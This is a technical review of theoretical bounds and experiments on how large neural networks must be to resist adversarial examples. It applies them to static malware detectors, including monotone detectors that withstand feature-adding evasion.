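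The other half of their result is that no network of width k can robustly memorise every dataset if rho is above 4,832 × n^(−2/k). Vardi and colleagues' network has a width of 12 whatever n is, so the budget it can withstand on worst-case data must shrink as n grows. The large constant makes this limit weak in practice. At rho = 0.9, it rules out a width of 12 only for datasets of more than 10^22 points. For 60,000 points, it requires a width of only three, compared with 636 from the null-space argument. In principle, though, the width it requires keeps growing with n, while the null-space requirement stays at rho² × d once n exceeds d.

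### Worst-case datasets and real ones

These lower bounds apply to a single network design that must be able to robustly memorise any dataset. A particular dataset may need a much narrower network. Suppose that files have 784 features but all lie in a 20-dimensional subspace. A first layer that projects files onto 20 perpendicular directions in that subspace preserves every distance between them, discards the part of any change that lies outside the subspace and makes no attack larger. By Egosi and colleagues' result for d = 20, the rest of the network then needs a width of only 26, for any rho below 1. In the worst-case dataset, by contrast, each feature is the only evidence that some file is malicious.

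The null-space argument also gives a test for a real detector with an ordinary first layer. For each pair of differently labelled files, the test projects the difference between them onto the span of the layer's weight vectors. If the projection is shorter than 2r, an allowed alteration to each file can make the first layer's output the same for both, so the network must mislabel one of them. Passing the test does not prove that the detector is robust, because the later layers can still mislabel altered files.

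The counting bound is less informative about individual datasets because it doesn't identify a hard one. Like Gao and colleagues' original bound, it concerns fitting every possible labelling, whereas a detector has to fit only one.

Real data also tend to have a small rho. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) assumes that training points are well separated compared with the attacker's changes, and confirms this on popular datasets. We can estimate rho roughly from Huster and colleagues' Euclidean distances between differently labelled images. If we ignore the closest 5 per cent of images and take half of the remaining minimum distance as the separation, a budget of 0.5 gives a rho of about 0.25 for MNIST and 0.22 for CIFAR-10. Worst-case datasets with those ratios would need first layers of 48 and 147 units. Including the closest pairs would raise rho and the bound, but the bound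 would still apply to worst-case data and not to these images.

Finding the true minimum for a given dataset is hard. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer of two units can robustly memorise a given dataset, so no algorithm can do this efficiently for every dataset unless P = NP. They do not prove this for larger networks.

Robust memorisation also covers only the training files. Li and colleagues prove a much larger lower bound for attacks on new files. For some pairs of well-separated classes, a network needs a number of parameters exponential in d to keep its error under attack low, even if a linear rule separates the classes and the budget is arbitrarily small. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the exponent depends on k instead of d. A linear rule that separates the classes may not be robust, because its margin can be far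 smaller than the separation. For example, when the dataset from the width proof has 784 features, the separation is 0.5 but the best linear rule has a margin of only 0.018.

Li and colleagues conjecture that this explains why adversarially trained networks are much less robust on new images than on their training images. But their proof also depends on a worst-case choice of classes. If a linear rule separates the real classes with a margin wider than the budget, its d weights and one constant are enough to classify new files robustly as well.

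## Experiments: do larger models withstand attack better?

Bubeck and Sellke compared their theorem with experiments on MNIST that Madry and colleagues published in 2018. Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained networks of several sizes and measured robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack. It jumped from about 10 per cent to about 90 per cent at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95 per cent at 3 million. (With ten digits to choose from, a network that gives the same answer for every image also scores about 10 per cent.)

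Ignoring constants and the noise factor, the theorem requires nd parameters for a slope of about 1. MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million, more than 200 times the model size at which accuracy jumped. Bubeck and Sellke therefore replaced the number of pixels with an effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways real images vary. They assumed a value between 15 and 150, which gives about 1 to 10 million parameters.

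They consider their prediction far more accurate than the classical rule of one parameter per example. That is generous if the prediction is judged by the jump, which comes at 200,000 parameters, about three times the classical figure of 60,000 and a fifth of the low end of their range. Their prediction fits the 3 million parameters of the most accurate networks better.

Bubeck and Sellke predicted that a robust model for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained robustly on ImageNet at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because nobody had trained a large enough one. They call this discussion highly speculative, and the table shows how much the prediction depends on the effective dimension.

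| Dataset | Dimension used | Where the dimension comes from | Predicted parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 784 | Every pixel | 47 million |
| MNIST | 15 to 150 | Bubeck and Sellke's assumption | 0.9 to 9 million |
| MNIST | Just over 10 | Published estimates that they cite | Just over 600,000 |
| ImageNet | 200,000 | Every colour value | 2.8 trillion |
| ImageNet | About 700 to 7,000 | Implied by their prediction | 10 to 100 billion |
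| ImageNet | About 40 | A published estimate that they cite | 560 million |

With the published estimate of 40, the predicted model size for ImageNet falls within the range already in use, so the bound no longer predicts a shortage of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke have a reason to expect a higher effective dimension, because under isoperimetry, data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. Shrinking the region to a tenth of its radius multiplies the effective dimension by 100, which would turn 40 into 4,000, but they do not measure the right scale for either dataset. The number of images is also uncertain. Robust ImageNet classifiers usually train on a subset of about 1.28 million images, and using that number divides every ImageNet prediction in the table by 11.

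The prediction also omits the factor τ²/σ². Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating a couple of per cent of error on MNIST as noise. If 2 per cent of labels are noise and the model fits them exactly, the factor is about 0.08, and the prediction falls to between 70,000 and 700,000 parameters. This range includes the observed jump, but a formula this adjustable would have fitted a jump almost anywhere. The theorem also concerns Euclidean slope and training error, whereas Madry and colleagues limited the largest change to any pixel and counted errors on new images.

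### Robust ImageNet models since the prediction

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench tests them with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as correct only if all four fail. On ImageNet the attacker may change every colour value by up to 4/255, or four steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The best model is a modified Swin-L, an architecture with about 200 million parameters. It labels 78.80 per cent of images correctly without an attack and 62.12 per cent under attack.

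*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also uses Swin-L, along with ConvNeXt-L, which is about the same size. Seven of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models in February 2025 were Swin-L, ConvNeXt-L, smaller versions of them, or models built on them. The newest entry on RobustBench dates from 2024, so stronger models may exist elsewhere.

The best of these models is about one-fiftieth of the lowest size that Bubeck and Sellke predicted, and it still fails on more than a third of images. This is consistent with their prediction but is weak evidence for it, because testing a lower bound on size requires models both above and below the bound, and all the leading models are below it.

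### Changing the width and little else

Published models differ in training data, architecture and training method as well as size, so comparing them is weak evidence about the effect of size. In *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) trained 26 small convolutional networks of five designs, with about 10,000 to 1 million parameters. He trained each one five times on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, without adversarial training. He then attacked them with FGSM and PGD, under several limits on how much any pixel could change. FGSM takes a single step in the direction that most increases the network's error. PGD, as used here, takes 20 smaller steps and returns to the nearest allowed image whenever a step exceeds the limit.

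Accuracy rose with size and then levelled off, and some larger networks were less robust than smaller ones. Borji's main plots average the accuracy with and without an attack, so part of the trend arises because larger networks recognise unaltered images better. When he divided each network's results by its accuracy on unaltered images, the trend weakened but remained.

A trend like this could also come from attacks that fail. PGD follows the slope of the network's error, so it can miss an adversarial example where the slope gives no useful direction. If this happened more often in large networks, they would only look more robust. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) set out to rule out this explanation in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and a ResNet, a deeper convolutional design, on CIFAR-10.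 They trained each design at ten widths, with and without adversarial training, and kept the other settings identical across widths.

Gupta and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images with PGD over a range of Euclidean budgets. Their example digit images use budgets of 1.5 for the fully connected networks and 0.8 for the convolutional ones. They repeated the tests with AutoAttack, and automated checks for six known kinds of attack failure found none. In all three designs, the widest networks made markedly fewer errors under attack than the narrowest, even where extra width no longer improved accuracy on unaltered images. Given the second attack and the checks, the trend is unlikely to be an artefact of weak attacks, at least for small datasets and ordinary training.

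They also tried to measure L, the quantity in Bubeck and Sellke's theorem. The product of the layers' steepest slopes is an upper bound on L, and it did not fall meaningfully as the networks grew. The steepest slope they found at points near the test images is a lower bound, and it was lower in the more robust fully connected networks and ResNets. The true L is between the two bounds, so the measurements don't show whether L falls as networks grow.

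### Comparing different architectures

Size predicts robustness much less reliably across architectures. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested families of widely used classifiers, each in several sizes. They tested ResNet, ShuffleNetV2 and YOLOv8 on ImageNet, and ResNet, MobileNetV2, RepVGG, ShuffleNetV2 and VGG on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes). They ran PGD and AutoAttack at eight budgets, from 1/255 to 8/255 per colour value, and divided accuracy under attack by accuracy without one.

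Larger models tended to be more robust than smaller ones in the same family, although the difference was sometimes marginal and some families did not show it. Khachaturov and Mullins found little correlation between size and robustness across different families. Parameter counts could therefore be of little help to someone choosing between two detectors of different designs.

Khachaturov and Mullins did better with a different measure, each trained model's effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of parameters that the data determine. It differs from the effective dimension in Bubeck and Sellke's prediction, which describes the images. Models with lower effective dimensionality were generally more robust, and within most families the larger models had lower values. In a separate test on adversarially trained networks, after they removed some poorly trained outliers, a drop of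 10 in effective dimensionality was associated with a rise of about 5.5 percentage points in relative accuracy under attack. But the measure requires a trained model, so a designer can't use it to decide in advance how large a detector to build.

Most of the networks in these comparisons had no adversarial training. Size seems to help more consistently when networks are trained adversarially. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) compares ResNets with 24, 43 and 58 million parameters and vision transformers with 22, 86 and 304 million, using five random seeds for each. Under adversarial training, accuracy tended to rise with size, and the largest network of each type was the most robust. However, the small networks with ordinary training had the best accuracy on unaltered images, and they had no robustness.

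Training details can hide the benefit of size. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the largest of three transformers at first did worse than the medium one against the first of AutoAttack's four attacks. Training the largest against a two-step version of FGSM raised its robust accuracy to 47.60 per cent, ahead of the medium one. The first result alone would have suggested that extra parameters had stopped helping.

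### Why extra width can make no difference

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) trained two-layer ReLU networks with between 100 and 8,000 units and found that the length of the input change needed to flip the labels was almost the same at every width. The training data were random points with random binary labels, with as many points as features. With 1,000 of each, nd is 1 million, so the networks ranged from about 100,000 parameters, a tenth of nd, to about 8 million, eight times nd.

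This does not contradict Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, which gives only a lower bound. A network with one unit per point can be robust on such data, but training does not produce one.

A simplified version of Vardi and colleagues' example shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 files, half of them malicious, and 1,000 features. File i has a value of 31.6 for feature i and zero for all the others. One possible network has one unit per feature, which switches on only when that feature exceeds 15.8. The units for malicious files add to the score, and the units for benign files subtract from it. No change shorter than 15.8 can flip a label, because it can neither switch off the file's own unit nor switch on another.

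A second network has no thresholds, and its weights are half as large. It gives every file the same score as the first network, +1 or −1, but its units respond to any positive value, however small. An attacker can take a malicious file and raise each of the 500 features that belong to benign files by about 0.13. Each feature lowers the score by only 0.004, but together they lower it by 2, from +1 to −1. The change has a length of only 2.8. The same change would have no effect on the first network, because each feature would stay below its threshold.

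Gradient training favours networks of the second kind. With the usual classification losses, training keeps increasing the scores after the network classifies every training point correctly, and the weights settle into certain proportions. Vardi and colleagues build on earlier proofs that these proportions satisfy the standard conditions for the smallest weights that give every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The network without thresholds reaches those scores with smaller weights. They prove that every two-layer ReLU network satisfying these conditions is vulnerable to small changes, whatever its width, as long as the training points are few and nearly perpendicular. The same change, either added or subtracted, flips the network's label for every training point.

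With d features, the proof covers only about √d random points, or roughly 30 when d is 1,000. In the accompanying experiments, the same attack still worked with d^1.5 points, or about 32,000 for 1,000 features, although only one width was tested with that many points. The networks were also trained until the loss was below 10^−30, far longer than anyone would train a real classifier. Von Berg and colleagues, whose networks mostly gained margin with width, stopped training once 99 per cent of training labels were right. The proof also does not cover adversarial training, which penalises the kind of weakness that the second network has.

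### Size, data and compute

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how the benefits of size and data trade off under adversarial training. They used eight convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million parameters and between 5 and 100 million artificial images that imitate CIFAR-10. The attacker could change every colour value by up to 8/255. The results fit a simple formula for the loss on test images, which combines errors with and without an attack:

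loss = A/p^α + B/n^β + E

Here p is the number of parameters, n is the number of training images and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Increasing p reduces only the first term. Too little data can therefore limit a network of any size, and so can E, which neither more parameters nor more data reduces.

Training compute is proportional to p times n. With good artificial images, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.48, and the best number of images as compute to the power of 0.52. The best use of 100 times the compute is therefore a network about 9 times as large, trained on about 11 times as many images. With the worst images, it was a network 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as many images, because additional poor images help less.

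They tested the formula by training a network with 79 million parameters on the same compute budget as the previous record holder, which had 267 million. The smaller network trained on more images and reached 71.59 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69 per cent for the larger one. They also calculated that a network half the best size needs only about 10 per cent more compute if it trains on enough extra data to compensate. Within limits, a smaller model can match a larger one by training on more examples.

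Extra data made these networks more robust, though nd might suggest the opposite as a practical rule, since increasing n raises nd and should make robustness harder for a network of fixed size. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only models that fit their training labels better than the noise level. These networks saw nearly every artificial image only once, so they had little opportunity to memorise noise.

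Their largest network reached 73.71 per cent after training on 500 million images. It has about 365 million parameters, judging by the sizes of shallower networks in the same family. The best CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel lists reaches 75.28 per cent using the same architecture with a modification made after training, so that gain did not require a larger network.

The formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90 per cent however large the network and dataset become. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 altered images that fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them, and the team judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. Assuming that people would correctly classify all the other images, average human accuracy would also be about 90 per cent. The attack budget is large enough to change the true class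 of those 727 images, so adding parameters could not help. The human test was small, but it suggests that part of the remaining error comes from how the benchmark defines an attack.

They estimate that even reaching human accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. They conclude that better training methods and architectures are more promising than size alone.

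### Newer scaling studies

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that, across a wide range of vision models, the attack success rate falls by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, which implies about 4 points for each doubling. The rate is an average over random changes, masks, added objects, and collections of corrupted or stylised images. None of these tests involves searching for the worst change within a budget, so the result is little evidence of how well larger models withstand an attacker who does.

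*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much compute robustness takes at each model size, although for text. It analyses experiments by Howe and colleagues on language models trained to recognise spam. It measures how much compute adversarial training needs to bring the attack success rate down to 10 per cent or less with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Larger models learn robustness from fewer examples, but each round of training takes more compute. When the training used a weaker attack based on random tokens, no model of any size reached the target.

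Compute can also be used when a model answers instead of when it is trained. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that letting vision-language models do more computation per answer can make them considerably more robust, but only if their training has prepared them to use it for this purpose. Most of the models it tests are small.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to find the smallest model that reaches a fixed target at each of several budgets. Such an experiment would directly test how the required size changes with the budget, r. Madry and colleagues' jump at 200,000 parameters is close to a minimum size, but only for MNIST at a single budget.

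Gupta and colleagues come closest, because they attacked networks of ten widths at many budgets. Their results could be used to find the narrowest network that reaches, say, 80 per cent accuracy at each budget. With a perfect attack, that width could never increase as the budget shrinks, so the useful result would be how quickly it falls. But these networks had no adversarial training, which might let a much smaller network reach the same target.

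A proper test would adversarially train networks of increasing size at each budget, several times each, and record the smallest that reaches the target. It would also have to count networks trained at larger budgets when finding the smallest for a given budget. Otherwise, an unlucky training run could make the required size appear to rise as the budget falls. The target would have to stay fixed because the best attainable accuracy rises as the budget shrinks. If the formula nd × r² described real training, halving the budget would divide the required size by four, until the size needed for plain accuracy became the limit.

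RobustBench allows a rough comparison because it has two attack budgets for CIFAR-10. At a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the best model Bunzel lists has a robust accuracy of 87.28 per cent and uses a network design with about 267 million parameters. At 8/255 per colour value, the best model is larger and reaches only 75.28 per cent. But each attacker can make changes that the other cannot. The first may alter a single colour value by 0.5, while the second may alter all 3,072 values by 0.03 each, which gives a Euclidean length of 1.7. The leaderboard also ranks models by accuracy, so researchers have no reason to submit the smallest model that reaches a given score.

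## Do the proofs' assumptions hold for malware?

Image researchers can limit an attacker to small changes because people notice large changes to a picture. Users don't inspect a program's bytes before running it. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) therefore argue in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that the size of a change hardly matters to a malware author, as long as the altered file still works.

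### Changes without a size limit

Off-the-shelf tools can automatically add any number of sections to a Windows program. Removing an imported function, a system routine the program declares it will use, requires the malware's source code, which people who rent malware may not have. Gimenez and colleagues therefore describe an attacker by a list of allowed transformations instead of a budget. They call a detector robust if no sequence of those transformations can change its verdict from malicious to benign.

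A norm can't express this difference between adding and removing, because a budget of 1,000 changed features allows 1,000 removals as well as 1,000 additions. Such a budget will also often exceed the separation. Suppose a piece of malware has ten features and a benign app has the same ten and four more. They differ in four features, so s is 2 when distance counts features, and a budget of 1,000 gives a rho of 500. The theorems about robust memorisation cover only a rho below 1.

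For an attacker who can only add features, the separation assumption becomes a requirement that no benign app contain every feature of a piece of malware. If one does, the attacker can add the app's remaining features to the malware and match it exactly, so no detector can catch every altered version of the malware and also clear the app. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) counted such cases among Android apps. With the 10,000 features that most detectors in its comparison use, some benign app contains every feature of 32 per cent of the malware. The figure falls to 14 per cent with 100,000 features, and to 3 per cent with every text string that the feature extractor produces. On these apps, the choice of features limits robustness, and adding parameters can't remove that limit.

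### Yes-or-no features and isoperimetry

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem assumes that every smooth function of the data stays close to its average. Suppose an app has 10,000 yes-or-no features, each decided by a fair coin. The number of features present averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. A weighted sum of the features with slope 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5.

Another function with slope 1 is the straight-line distance from an app to the nearest one with at most 5,000 features. An app with 5,050 features must lose 50, so its distance is √50, or about 7, while about half of all apps are at distance zero. The standard deviation is about 3.4, seven times that of the weighted sum. The constant c in the isoperimetry condition must therefore be about 46 times as large, which reduces the effective number of features, d/c, from 10,000 to at most 220 or so. In general, it falls to around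 twice the square root of d. A proof designed for yes-or-no features could recover some of this loss, because very large deviations are still rare.

Bubeck and Sellke allow other distances, so we could count changed features instead. L is then the most that changing one feature can change the score. If the features are independent, the probability that the score is 1 or more away from its average is at most 2 × exp(−2/(dL²)), by McDiarmid's inequality. L must be 1/k or less to guarantee that changing k features won't change the verdict. Repeating the argument about coin-flip labels then gives a log N of at least about nk²/d. With 10,000 features, this exceeds the size needed for plain fitting only if the attacker can change more than about 100 of them.

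Features in real software are not independent, since adding one library can bring in dozens at once. They are also sparse. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) describes a public dataset of features from Windows programs. It sorts the names of imported functions into 1,024 numbered bins. The paper's example file imports 41 functions, so at least 983 of its bins are empty. A bin that is nearly always empty barely varies, so it adds little to the effective number of features.

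Malware also comes in families of related programs. The *EMBER2024* dataset (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,787 families, 12 of which supply 34 per cent of the malicious files. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem allows clustered data, but for 6,787 clusters its formal condition would require about 940 million training files, even at a fit gain of 1, and EMBER2024 has 2.6 million. The comparison assumes that each family forms one well-behaved cluster, which nobody seems to have checked.

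### Wrong labels and where training stops

Both datasets take their labels from antivirus products. Anderson and Roth label a file benign if no product flagged it and malicious if more than 40 did, and they call the result a relatively "easy" dataset. Joyce and colleagues label a file malicious only if five unrelated products flag it, and benign only if none does in a new scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. They discard everything in between, which removes many of the files with the least reliable labels. Herzog and colleagues count an app as malware after only two detections, which probably causes more labeling errors.

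Even strict labeling rules will leave some errors. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that all roughly 70 antivirus products missed at first. Later scans caught these files, but any malware that stays undetected for longer will be labeled benign.

Some wrong labels don't count as noise, though. If antivirus products consistently miss a whole malware family, the family's features predict the benign label, so a model can learn this mistake without fitting noise.

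Bubeck and Sellke's condition on the number of examples also rules out small amounts of noise. For a single cluster and 95 per cent confidence, n × tau² has to be at least about 50,800. With 600,000 files, tau has to be at least 0.29. Since tau can't exceed σ², about 8 per cent of the labels would have to be wrong, and the model would have to learn all of the wrong ones. That is hard to believe of files that more than 40 products flagged or none did. (A more careful proof would probably lower the threshold.)

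Nobody appears to have measured σ² for either dataset, so it is unclear whether existing detectors train below it.

### Which law covers tree ensembles

The baseline detectors for both datasets are tree ensembles trained with LightGBM. Hugging Face's *EMBER2024 Classifiers* offers 14 of them for download. Tree ensembles have no finite Lipschitz constant L, so Bubeck and Sellke's theorem and the extensions that require a finite L don't apply to them. That leaves von Berg and colleagues' law for finite families of classifiers.

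On a real computer, tree ensembles of a given size form a finite family. Let N be the number of ensembles in it. By default, LightGBM builds 100 trees with up to 31 leaves each. Suppose every leaf output and every threshold takes 32 bits. Each split needs about 11 more bits to select one of 2,381 features and 2 to record the shape of the tree. The whole ensemble then takes up to about 235,000 bits, so the natural log of N is at most about 163,000. Von Berg and colleagues state their corollary only for a log N of at least n, the number of files. With 600,000 files, an ensemble needs about 11,400 leaves to meet that condition, nearly four times the default maximum of 3,100.

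Larger ensembles qualify, but the corollary's minimum size for them is small. Suppose the best ensemble in the family mislabels 1 per cent of new files and the trained one makes no errors on its training files, so tau is 0.01. Leaving out constants, the minimum size nd × S² × tau² is then about 143,000 × S². Even an average margin of 1, which is as long as a typical file's whole feature vector, would require only 143,000 parameters for 600,000 files. The corollary also assumes isoperimetry and a connected input space, but yes-or-no features never form a connected space.

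### The formula applied to EMBER

Ignoring these problems, we can put EMBER's numbers into nd/L² with L = 1. The 2018 release has 600,000 labelled training files, according to *Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning* (2021), and 2,381 features, which gives about 1.43 billion parameters. EMBER2024 has 2,626,000 training files and 2,568 features, which gives 6.74 billion. Its Android, Linux and PDF files use only 696 of those features, which lowers the total to 6.21 billion.

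The effective dimensions of 20 and 200 in the table are guesses, chosen to show how much the answer depends on them. The last column assumes that 1 per cent of the labels are wrong and that the model learns all of them, which multiplies each figure by about 0.04.

| Dataset | Effective features | nd | With 1 per cent wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMBER, 2018 release | 2,381 | 1.43 billion | 57 million |
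| EMBER, 2018 release | 200 | 120 million | 4.8 million |
| EMBER, 2018 release | 20 | 12 million | 480,000 |
| EMBER2024 | 2,568 | 6.74 billion | 270 million |
| EMBER2024 | 200 | 525 million | 21 million |
| EMBER2024 | 20 | 52.5 million | 2.1 million |

Anderson and Roth trained their baseline with LightGBM's default settings, which allow at most 3,100 leaves and 3,000 splits. Counting one output for each leaf, and a feature and a threshold for each split, the baseline stores at most 9,100 numbers. The largest figure for EMBER is about 157,000 times that, and the smallest is 53 times. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with 2,048 leaves each would store about 6.1 million numbers, which falls short of every EMBER figure in the third column but meets two of the three in the last.

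None of this shows that the baseline is too small, because the figures for a single dataset already differ by a factor of nearly 3,000 and L = 1 is an arbitrary choice. Setting L = 1 would guarantee a margin equal to the length of a typical file's feature vector. At L = 10, every figure is 100 times smaller. With all 2,381 features and 1 per cent wrong labels, the formula would then give about 571,000 parameters, fewer than one per file.

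The constants make an even larger difference. With the constants in Bubeck and Sellke's simplest version, the bound for all 2,381 features and 1 per cent wrong labels requires a log N of only about 230 at L = 1, which about ten 32-bit parameters can provide. The designer also partly determines d. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) trained MalConv on 2 million Windows programs, each padded to 2.1 million bytes, so nd is 4.2 trillion, although the detector does the same job as one that reads 2,381 features. The calculation illustrates how the formula grows with n and d, but it does not give a minimum size for any detector.

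### Withstanding additions without extra parameters

If a monotone classifier detects a malicious file, an attacker cannot evade it by adding to the file. Let x be the file's list of features and x′ the list after the additions, so that no entry of x′ is lower than the matching entry of x. A score f is monotone if f(x′) is at least f(x) for every such pair. If f(x) reaches the threshold for a malicious verdict, then f(x′) does too, however much the attacker adds.

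The proof does not depend on the number of parameters. A linear rule is monotone if none of its weights is negative, and it has d weights and a constant, like any other linear rule. Suppose a detector gives an app 2 points for sending text messages, 1 for reading contacts and −2 for containing a popular game library, with a threshold of 2.5. An app that sends messages and reads contacts scores 3. Adding the game library lowers its score to 1, which is below the threshold, so the detector misses it. If the library's weight is zero, the score stays at 3.

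The size of a robust network can depend heavily on which changes the attacker can make. In the worst-case dataset from the proof about network width, each malicious file has a single feature and the benign file has none. With 784 features and a rho of 0.9, if the attacker can change files in any direction, a robust network needs at least 636 units in its first layer, which means at least 499,260 parameters. If the attacker can only add features to malicious files, a single unit with 785 parameters is enough. It sums the features and flags any total above 1/2.

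Bubeck and Sellke's bound doesn't rule this out, because it limits the slope in every direction. A monotone score can rise steeply when someone adds a malicious feature, which makes L large but doesn't help the attacker.

### What monotonicity costs in accuracy

A monotone detector loses accuracy on unaltered files because it can't use the presence of a benign feature as evidence that a file is safe. In 2018, Fleshman and colleagues retrained MalConv and a linear model of six-byte sequences without negative weights. MalConv's accuracy fell from 94.1 to 89.4 per cent, and the linear model's from 95.5 to 91.1 per cent. Most of the loss was missed malware, with the share that MalConv missed rising from 2.8 to 11.2 per cent.

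Appending content to 1,000 malicious files fooled the ordinary MalConv in 95.4 per cent of cases and the constrained version in 0.6 per cent, though the proof seems to imply that the second figure should be zero. The exceptions arose because MalConv pads short files with a special value, which it had learned to treat as slightly malicious. Appended content replaced some of this padding, so adding to the file also removed slightly malicious values from the detector's input.

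Every stage of the detector has to be monotone. Fleshman and colleagues argue that a network is safe if its last layer has no negative weights or inputs, but an earlier layer can lower those inputs when the attacker adds features. Herzog and colleagues tested a network with only its last layer constrained, and the strongest attack fooled it every time.

### Every robust detector has a monotone part

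Gimenez and colleagues prove that a monotone detector is robust if the attacker can only increase the features the detector reads. They also prove a converse, that every robust detector can be written as a preprocessing step followed by a monotone function.

The converse has a simple proof. The preprocessing step can compute the detector's own verdict, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. Because the detector is robust, no allowed transformation can lower the verdict from 1 to 0, so the verdict is a feature that the attacker can only increase. The monotone function then returns it unchanged. (Gimenez and colleagues use the score instead of the verdict, although their definition of robustness protects only the verdict.) Because this proof puts the whole detector in the preprocessing step, the theorem doesn't show how to find that step or how large it has to be. Against attackers who can do more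 than add, a robust detector might still need many parameters in its preprocessing step.

For some attacks the preprocessing is simple. Suppose an attacker can replace calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to an equivalent one, CreateFileEx. The count of CreateFile calls can then fall, but the total for the two functions stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues built a system, ERDALT, that learns such sums from recorded attacks. Its first layer computes weighted sums of the features, and training discourages these sums from decreasing when the recorded attacks are applied. A monotone network then turns the sums into a score.

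They tested each of several detectors with eight attacks, allowing a minute for each attack, on 200 malicious files that the detector had caught. The table also gives each detector's AUC, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one.

| Detector | Features | AUC (%) | Files that withstood every attack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5 | 75.0 |
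| Monotone boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7 | 73.5 |
| Boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2 | 100 |
| Boosted trees | EMBER features that no recorded attack lowered | 93.8 | 100 |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0 | 96.0 |

Monotonicity did not help on the full EMBER features, because some of their values fall when the attacker adds content. For example, EMBER records the share of a file's bytes that have each value, so adding bytes of one value lowers the share of all the others. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features by hand, such as the number of sections, that are hard to reduce without the source code. With these features, even ordinary trees withstood nearly every attack, so most of the gain came from the features rather than the monotone constraint.

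Of the two perfect results, the one for monotone trees on the hand-chosen features is stronger, because it is backed by a proof that holds as long as the attacker can't lower those features. The ordinary trees in the fifth row have only the test result, and no successful evasions in 200 files is compatible with a true evasion rate of about 1.5 per cent. The recorded attacks also came from the same software package as the test attacks, so a new kind of transformation might evade these trees more often.

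### Cheaper monotone detectors

Herzog and colleagues reduce the loss of accuracy by constraining only the last part of the detector. Their system, MalSets, scores an Android app in four steps:

- A general-purpose text model, which they do not retrain, turns each feature's name into 3,072 numbers.
- A small network turns those into 200 new numbers for each feature.
- For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps the highest value that any feature in the app produces.
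- A linear rule without negative weights adds up the 200 maxima.

Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the score can't fall. The small network in the second step needs no constraint because it handles each feature separately. This network has about 1.68 million parameters, and the linear rule has 201. The version without the constraint has the same number of parameters.

Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained on apps from 2021 and tested over 30 months, up to December 2024, adding 400 newly labelled apps to the training data each month. F1 combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

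| Type of detector | F1 without the constraint (%) | F1 when monotone (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear rule | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 |

Monotone MalSets performs about as well as ordinary boosted trees, but its F1 is a fifth lower than that of its unconstrained version. Part of its advantage over the other monotone detectors comes from reading every feature name, including names that first appeared after training. When limited to the usual 10,000 features, its F1 is 35.0.

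The attacks inserted up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps. The strongest attack evaded the unconstrained version on 96.5 per cent of the malware that this version had previously detected, and no attack evaded the monotone version. But retraining can make up much of the difference. When the attacked apps entered the monthly retraining, the unconstrained version had an F1 of 36.7, close to the monotone version's 38.4. The unconstrained version's F1 fell to 30.3 when the attacker kept modifying each app until analysts were also unlikely to select it for labelling.

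### Removed and rewritten content

Monotonicity doesn't protect against an attacker who removes a malicious feature, because removing it can lower the score. Packing can remove many features at once, because it compresses or encrypts a program until it runs and so hides much of its content from a static detector. Joyce and colleagues found signs of known packing tools in 99,235 files, or about 6 per cent of their malware. Fleshman and colleagues leave packed files to detectors that run the program and monitor its behaviour.

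Herzog and colleagues also exclude removal and obfuscation from their guarantee. They add that monotonicity doesn't prevent poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Monotonicity also allows false alarms, since anyone who can add malicious features to a harmless program may get it flagged.

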